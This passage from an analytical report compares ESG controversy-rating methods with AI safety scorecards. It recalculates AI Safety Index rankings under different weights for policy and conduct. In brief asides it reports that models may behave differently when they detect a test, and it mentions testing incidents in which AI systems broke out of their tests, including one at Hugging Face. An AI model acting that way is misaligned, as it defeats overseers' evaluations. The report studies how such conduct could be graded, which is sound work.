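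Sustainalytics' *ESG Controversies Research Methodology Update* (2025) announced that from September 2025 Sustainalytics would assess an event's impact on the world separately from the financial risk to the company involved. For impact, its analysts consider how severe the harm was, how far it spread, what the company did to repair it and how much of it the company was responsible for. Only the financial assessment affects Sustainalytics' main ESG rating. Events in categories 1 and 2 no longer lower that rating, though Sustainalytics still shows them to clients.

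Safety graders should copy the impact assessment, not the financial one, because an AI incident that badly hurt people with no means to sue might pose little financial risk to the developer. Still, investors and members of the public can both learn something from seeing the two assessments side by side.

RepRisk, a Swiss data company, scores only conduct. According to The Good Lobby (2024), a civic group that assessed ESG raters, RepRisk intentionally leaves out what companies say about themselves. The study of the White House commitments did the reverse, accepting evidence only from companies. RepRisk's *Unparalleled accuracy* says that its software screens over 2.5 million documents a day in 23 languages, and that analysts then judge each incident's severity, novelty and reach, which depends on how influential the source is.

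RepRisk's main index runs from 0 to 100 and falls again when new criticism stops. RepRisk also reports a company's highest value over the past two years, so a scandal remains visible for a while after coverage of it ends. RepRisk's *Company Report* maps the issues behind a company's record over both two and ten years. An AI scorecard could likewise keep old lapses on record after they stop affecting the current grade.

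RepRisk's rule against using companies' self-disclosures would have protected it from being misled by Volkswagen's sustainability reports. But under the same rule, an AI grader would have to rely on journalists to report a company's own admissions, such as Anthropic's disclosure of its testing incidents. A better rule is to accept a company's admissions against its own interest and ask for outside evidence for its favorable claims.

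### Volkswagen before and after September 2015

Volkswagen misled raters about both its policies and its performance. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

On 10 September 2015, the managers of the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named Volkswagen the leader of its industry group. Volkswagen said it had scored 91 points out of 100 and done particularly well on compliance and climate strategy. A week earlier, it had privately admitted to American regulators that it used software to cheat emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company on 18 September, and on 29 September the managers announced that they would remove Volkswagen from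 the indices.

Controversy screening therefore worked quickly once a regulator had publicly accused Volkswagen, but it had missed the fraud for years. The most useful earlier clue was a set of road tests that researchers at West Virginia University published in May 2014. Two of the three diesel cars they tested were Volkswagens, and one of them exceeded the emissions limit by as much as 35 times. But the researchers called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, so a news search for allegations against Volkswagen would not have found the results.

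Volkswagen's governance gave raters a different reason for concern, because two related families, a German state and Qatar held most of the votes. In January 2015 MSCI raised the average weight of corporate governance in its ratings from 12% to 22% and began deducting points from a perfect score for each weakness it found. A rater could justifiably have marked Volkswagen down over who could challenge its management, but the lower rating would not have identified the engine fraud.

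Researchers estimated that excess pollution from the diesel cars Volkswagen had already sold would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. Under MSCI's present rules, that would make the case very severe on the grid. Because Volkswagen also had a direct role and the scandal was ongoing, it would score 0.

However, the rule on cover-ups would not change Volkswagen's score. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included obstructing justice, but a cover-up raises a case's severity by one level, and this case would already be at the highest. Concealment would lower a company's score from 4 to 1 in a moderate case but leave it at 0 in a very severe one. MSCI's scale therefore deters concealment least in companies that have the most to hide. A grader of AI developers could fix this by recording concealment as a separate lapse with its own penalty.

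Volkswagen's official emissions test results were evidence about its conduct, and they were false, although the case is often described as a contrast between good policies and bad conduct. The fraud came to light because outsiders measured the cars in conditions the software did not recognise as a test. Graders of AI developers face a similar difficulty, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test, even if its developer never intended that. Screening the news cannot replace independent tests of the models that companies release.

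### Why raters disagree

Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters, including MSCI and Sustainalytics, in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from two leading agencies correlate at 0.92. To find out why the ESG ratings differed, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and rebuilt the ratings for 924 companies.

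"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" attributes 56% of the disagreement between raters to measurement, meaning that they used different indicators for the same subject. One rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Scope, meaning which subjects a rater covered, accounted for 38%, and how raters weighted the subjects accounted for only 6%. The paper also found that a rater who scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others, which suggests that an overall impression may influence the separate scores.

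AI scorecards differ in the same ways. One grader may judge a developer's security by the detail in its framework and another by whether anyone has broken in, so their grades could differ sharply even if both gave security the same weight. A grader should therefore explain what evidence it used for each subject before explaining how it weighted the subjects.

### Do companies that profess responsibility behave better?

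In *Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?* (2022), Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal tested claims of responsibility against official records of violations. They compared 147 American mutual funds that called themselves ESG funds with 2,428 other funds from 2010 to 2018. Each comparison was between funds run by the same financial firm in the same year, so differences between fund managers could not explain the results.

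The ESG funds held shares in companies with higher average ESG scores but worse records of compliance with labour and environmental laws. The scores rose with the amount a company voluntarily disclosed, but were not associated with its compliance record or its actual carbon emissions.

In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, the same researchers studied companies whose chief executives had signed a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business lobby, promising to serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. The signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often, and paid more in penalties, than other companies in their industries.

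A company under criticism may have more reason to sign, and inspectors may look harder at well-known companies, so neither result shows that making a promise causes misconduct. But the findings are a good reason to give no lasting credit for a signature, such as the credit Mistral received in the AI Safety Index for signing the Seoul commitments. They also suggest that graders who reward disclosure should present the score as a measure of disclosure rather than safety.

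### Company size and media attention

Being large can raise a company's score on the disclosure half of an ESG rating and lower it on the controversy half. In *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* (2020), Samuel Drempetic, Christian Klein and Bernhard Zwergel found that larger companies, and those with more resources for providing ESG data, scored higher in Thomson Reuters ratings. A company with a big sustainability department can answer more of a rater's questions without behaving any better.

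Controversy scores have the opposite bias, because journalists write more about famous companies. Refinitiv, the successor to the Thomson Reuters ratings business, corrected for this by giving each controversy a weight of 0.33 at a large company, 0.67 at a medium-sized company and 1 at a small company.

That correction would help little with AI developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta would all count as large, and a fixed discount would also excuse failures that had nothing to do with publicity. RepRisk's weighting of incidents by the reach of the source could make the bias worse, since an incident reported on the front page of a global newspaper can count for more than an identical one in a local paper. Its search in 23 languages is a better practice to copy, because it might find cases at Chinese developers that the AI Safety Index missed.

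### The case for scoring policies

Defenders of policy-based ESG scores argue that critics judge them by the wrong standard. MSCI says its rating measures resilience to financial risk, and Eco-Business reports that a 2024 MSCI study found a historical correlation between higher ratings and a lower cost of capital. That supports the claim that the ratings contain useful financial information, although good management may explain both the better policies and the lower cost of capital.

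Independent research offers stronger support. In *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News*, George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon found that the average of several raters' scores predicted later news about companies' ESG performance, though less well when the raters disagreed. This is compatible with Raghunandan and Rajgopal's results, because they looked at official violations rather than news. Averaging several raters' scores may also cancel out some of each rater's errors.

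ESG raters, like readers of AI safety frameworks, can also assess a policy before anyone is harmed. Controversy screening alone would have given investors no warning of the diesel fraud until regulators announced it. Eco-Business notes that critics of SpaceX objected to share rules that give Elon Musk outsized voting power, a weakness investors can see before it affects any decision.

Some raters explicitly combine evidence from policies and conduct. Clarity AI, which sells ratings of over 37,000 entities, uses policies to check whether a company has a system for managing a risk and treats controversies as "real-world validation". This division is sensible as long as readers remember that an absence of controversies is very weak evidence that the system works.

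### What AI graders can borrow

| Feature | In ESG ratings | For AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity levels | MSCI's grid of harm and scale | Usable, with changes for potential harm |
| Company's role | Direct or indirect | Usable, though chatbots blur the line |
| Expiry | MSCI removes quiet cases after one to four years | Usable, if expiry requires a repair |
| Cap or flag | Common | Usable now |
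| Number of companies | Over 296,000 in RepRisk's database | Nine in the AI Safety Index |
| Court and regulatory records | Decades of penalties in many industries | Few rulings, and apparently none under SB 53 |
| History | More than 17 years of RepRisk data | Frameworks since 2023 |

The expiry dates that ESG raters put on controversies need the most care. A developer may replace a model within months, so an old incident can say little about its current product. But the habits that led to the incident may persist, and a lack of news doesn't show that the company has changed them. A grader could start the expiry period when an outsider confirms the fix, and restart it if the same failure recurs. Under MSCI's rules, xAI's release of a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty would probably be a minor case, if it qualified as a case at all. It would have expired about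 a year later, even though xAI responded by removing the limit.

ISS STOXX, another rater, reports three things separately under its *Norm-Based Research Methodology*: how severe an allegation is, what the company has done about it, and whether an authoritative body has reviewed it. AI scorecards lack this separation, and a grader that adopted it could list a grave but unproven allegation without presenting it as established fact.

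AI graders can't yet test their scores the way ESG researchers do because, as the table shows, they have too few companies to compare. RepRisk covers so many companies that researchers can compare one with hundreds of similar ones. With only nine companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test. If framework scores correlated with later conduct at 0.54, the level at which ESG raters agree with one another, a study of nine developers would probably miss the relationship. Graders could learn more by tracking individual promises. Nine companies with 40 promises each would provide 360 observations, though promises by the same company would not be fully independent.

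AI developers also lack the long record of inspections and fines that Raghunandan and Rajgopal could use. Labour inspectors visit factories and publish violations whether or not a journalist is interested, but nobody does this for AI developers on a comparable scale.

The most serious difficulty is that ESG raters mostly wait for harm to happen. MSCI treats harm that has not happened yet as "minimal", along with procedural failings that caused little or no damage. Suppose a developer released a model that could help novices make a biological weapon, and nobody used it that way. Even if the release put millions of people at risk, MSCI's grid would rate it a moderate case at most, with a score of 4, the same score as an accident that killed nine people.

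That ranking may suit an investor who wants to know about existing scandals, but it would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Graders of AI developers would have to rate a dangerous near miss by what could plausibly have happened and how many safeguards stood in the way. The 2026 break-ins during testing show that some warnings come early. But a graver failure may come without one, and a grader would then have to judge the company beforehand by only its tests, safeguards and plans.

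## How the rankings change when conduct counts for more

The AI Safety Index gives each company one grade for its safety framework and another for current harms, so readers can weight the two differently and see whether the ranking changes. The calculations below are not the Future of Life Institute's own, but they use the letter grades it published in July 2026.

### Two grades and one weight

Take a company's grade for Safety Frameworks as its policy score and its grade for Current Harms as its conduct score. On the institute's scale, a B- is worth 2.7 points, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F nothing. The weight on conduct, w, runs from 0, where only the framework counts, to 1, where only conduct does:

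Score = (1 − w) × policy + w × conduct

OpenAI has a C+ for policy and a C for conduct, so at w = 0.5 it scores 0.5 × 2.3 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.15.

| Company | Policy | Conduct | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.30 | 2.24 | 2.15 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
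| Meta | C- | D- | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| xAI | D | F | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the top three places however much conduct counts, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie if only conduct counts. Below them, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rise from joint sixth on policy alone to joint fourth on conduct alone. Meta falls from fourth to a tie with DeepSeek, and xAI falls from fifth to joint last with Mistral.

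The Index gives the two domains equal weight (w = 0.5). At that weight, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie. Meta's lead of 0.44 over Z.ai in the published ranking therefore comes from the other four domains, mainly Risk Assessment and Governance, where Meta has a D+ in each and Z.ai an F.

### Where companies change places

If one company leads on policy and another on conduct, they change places when the weight on conduct equals the policy gap divided by the sum of the two gaps. xAI leads Z.ai by 0.3 points on policy and trails it by 1.7 on conduct, so their scores are equal at a weight of 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 1.7) = 0.15.

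| Change | Policy gap | Conduct gap | Crossing point | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud pass xAI | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.38 |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud pass Meta | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| DeepSeek passes xAI | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.23 to 1 |

xAI's fifth place therefore depends on readers giving conduct very little weight. Meta's fourth place is safer, but anyone who thinks conduct matters more than policy would put Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud ahead of it.

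The last column is there because each letter grade covers a range of scores. The institute's figures show that it rounds domain scores down. Meta's six letters average 1.05, but its published overall score is 1.32. Rounding each domain to the nearest grade could explain a gap of at most 0.21, so some of Meta's actual domain scores must be further above their letters than that kind of rounding allows. A C- can stand for anything from 1.7 to just under 2.0, and an F for anything below 0.7.

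Rounding makes the third crossing point almost useless, because xAI's F for conduct could represent a score just below DeepSeek's D-. Rounding can't remove Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, since Anthropic has the higher letter on both measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same letter for conduct, but rounding could hide a difference that would reverse their order if conduct counted for enough.

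Changing the weight of Current Harms within the full six-domain Index has less effect. The domain now counts for a sixth of the total. If it counted for a third and the other five shared the rest equally, all nine companies would keep their published order, though xAI would lead DeepSeek by less than 0.01 points. Z.ai would pass Meta only if Current Harms counted for more than about 42%.

### The choice of conduct measure

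Current Harms is a rough measure of conduct, since four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, and Meta has no result on any of them. If Meta had a D+ instead of its D-, it would stay ahead of Z.ai until w reached 0.71.

Risk Assessment is another reasonable choice. It measures what a developer does before release, while Current Harms is mostly about the product afterwards. Putting Risk Assessment into the same formula changes the result considerably.

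| Conduct measure | Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud pass xAI | Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud pass Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | Above 0.15 | Above 0.50 |
| Average of Current Harms and Risk Assessment | Above 0.38 | Never |
| Risk Assessment | Never | Never |

Giving more weight to conduct helps the two Chinese companies only if conduct is measured by recorded harms and benchmark results. It doesn't help them if conduct is measured by whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, because both have an F for Risk Assessment. Under that second measure, Anthropic would also lose its lead at w = 1 and tie with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since all three have a C+ for Risk Assessment.

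Giving conduct more weight does not by itself settle much about the ranking, because the choice of evidence can matter more than the weights, as it did for the ESG ratings that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared.

### How secure is Anthropic's lead?

Anthropic scores 2.7 at every weight because its policy and conduct grades are the same. This score is less stable than it looks, because when conduct has a high weight, most of the score comes from the conduct grade. The next table lowers Anthropic's conduct grade and keeps every other grade the same.

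| Anthropic's conduct grade | Score at w = 0.5 | Place | Score at w = 0.8 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B- (published) | 2.70 | First | 2.70 | First |
| C+ | 2.50 | First | 2.38 | First |
| C | 2.35 | First | 2.14 | First |
| C- | 2.20 | First | 1.90 | Third |

If Anthropic's conduct grade fell three steps to a C-, it would rank behind OpenAI once the weight on conduct, w, passed 0.57, and also behind Google DeepMind once w passed 0.7. With a C, it would still lead at any w below 1.

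The previous edition gives some idea of how likely a three-step fall is. Between the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Z.ai's grade in Current Harms rose two steps and Meta's fell two. Anthropic and OpenAI each rose one, and Google DeepMind and xAI kept the same letter. A three-step fall would be larger than any of these changes, but half a year of grades is a short record, and the institute added two indicators to the domain between the two editions.

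The same formula produces different rankings when applied to the December grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had a C+ for their frameworks, so any weight on conduct put Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third. By July OpenAI was ahead of Google DeepMind at every weight below 1. Z.ai passed xAI only at conduct weights above 0.38 and never passed Meta. The order of second and third place and Meta's position relative to Z.ai are too recent to treat as settled.

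xAI already had an F for Current Harms in December 2025, before the sexualised images spread on X. Its letter could not fall any further, whatever Grok did next. A grader who uses letters loses sight of how bad conduct is once a company reaches the bottom of the scale, which matters most when conduct has a heavy weight.

### After the evidence cut-off

The Future of Life Institute's July grades are out of date on conduct, because the evidence cut-off came before the OpenAI and Anthropic testing incidents described in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In early December, the Summer 2026 edition was still the latest listed on the institute's home page.

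Nobody knows how the reviewers would grade those incidents. If, for example, they took a full letter grade off the conduct score of all four companies that disclosed or confirmed testing incidents, Anthropic would fall to a C-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to a D, and Meta to an F.

| Company | New conduct grade | Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud pass it above |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C- | Never (they tie at w = 1) |
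| OpenAI | D | 0.70 |
| Google DeepMind | D | 0.65 |
| Meta | F | 0.37 |

A uniform deduction for known incidents could move Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud up to second place without anyone having checked whether their own tests were better contained. It would mainly reward them for having no incidents on record. It would also be unfair among the four developers with known incidents, because it would treat OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face the same as cases about which the public knows much less.

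### A cap instead of a weight

A weighted average lets a company offset a poor framework with a good conduct grade. At w = 0.5, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rise from 0.7 to 1.2, although neither has published a framework. A cap can only lower a score, so a company cannot raise its score by having few recorded harms.

Two versions of a cap appear below. The fixed cap limits a company with a D- or an F for conduct to a score of at most 1.0. The stricter cap prevents any company from scoring above its conduct grade.

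| Company | Policy alone | Average at w = 0.5 | Fixed cap | Capped at conduct grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| OpenAI | 2.30 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.70 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| xAI | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
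| Mistral | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fixed cap works badly here. Meta loses 0.7 points, while xAI, which has the worse conduct grade, loses nothing because its framework score was already only 1.0, so the two end up tied. The stricter cap works better. It moves xAI to the bottom and lowers Meta only to the level of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The stricter cap also removes the need to choose w, but it makes the result depend on the lower grade. If Anthropic's conduct grade fell to a C-, its score would drop to 1.7 and it would be third, however good its framework was. I would still prefer this cap to a heavy weight on conduct, as long as disputed incidents don't lower the conduct grade, because a company gains nothing under the cap merely by escaping notice.

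A geometric average is a compromise between the two. With equal weights, a grader multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which penalises a company whose scores are far apart. Meta and Z.ai would each get 1.09 instead of 1.20. xAI would get zero because its F counts as zero. That result is an artefact of the scale, since the F could stand for 0.35, which would give xAI 0.59. A grader using this method therefore needs the unrounded scores.

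### The same test on two other scorecards

Eight companies appear in both SaferAI's framework ratings and Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. SaferAI's ratings are a purer measure of policy than the Index's scores, and the study provides a different measure of conduct. Wang and colleagues released their data partly so that others could calculate alternative scores.

| Company | SaferAI framework score | White House score | Average at w = 0.5 |
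|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 83.3% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Google | 20% | 76.7% | 48.3% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73.3% | 45.7% |
| Meta | 21% | 66.7% | 43.8% |
| Amazon | 18% | 66.7% | 42.3% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43.3% | 25.7% |

OpenAI takes the lead from Anthropic once the weight on conduct exceeds 0.23. Google passes Meta at only 0.09, and Microsoft passes Meta at 0.31.

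The first of those figures, the 0.23 at which OpenAI takes the lead, depends on how the scores are scaled and which points are counted. The eight companies' White House scores span 40 points and their SaferAI scores only 26, so the White House study has more influence on the average than w alone would give it. Rescaling both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 raises the figure to 0.32. Leaving out the White House study's automatic points, on the original scale, lowers it to 0.14.

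OpenAI and Anthropic are one point apart on SaferAI's scale and one indicator apart in the White House study, so it is sensible to treat them as about level on both. The evidence is also old, since the White House scores stop at the end of 2024. Stelling and colleagues argue that such assessments complement rather than contradict one another because they measure different parts of safety practice. That is a good reason to print the two columns side by side without an average.

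### What published sensitivity tests look like

Nobody appears to have published such a test for a scorecard of AI companies. These tests are more common for indices that rank countries. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which grades countries on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, cites a warning by the statistician Saltelli that an index without such a test can be "constructed to tell any story."

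That index compares rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Giving all its categories equal weight produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.995 with the original. Switching to a geometric mean produced a correlation of 0.982 and moved countries by about one place on average.

By the same measure, the ranking of the nine AI companies on policy alone has a correlation of about 0.91 with their ranking on an equal mix of policy and conduct, and about 0.74 with their ranking on conduct alone. The comparison with the country index isn't quite fair, because that index had fairly even weights to start with, while these figures come from adding a measure that previously had no weight. But they show that policy and conduct are far from interchangeable, even with the same three companies at the top of both lists.

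*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) is a closer parallel because its weights are very uneven, with government policy on AI counting for 0.6 and the work of civil society groups for 0.1. Switching to equal weights significantly changed the ranks of a handful of countries. Using geometric averages changed the ranking more than any other choice, especially when combined with equal weights.

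The Future of Life Institute could run these tests better than any outsider because it has the unrounded average for every domain. It could publish those averages without revealing how any reviewer voted, and readers could then replace the wide ranges above with exact crossing points. It could also ask reviewers to grade incidents separately from benchmarks, so that readers who want conduct to count for more would have a score that measures it.
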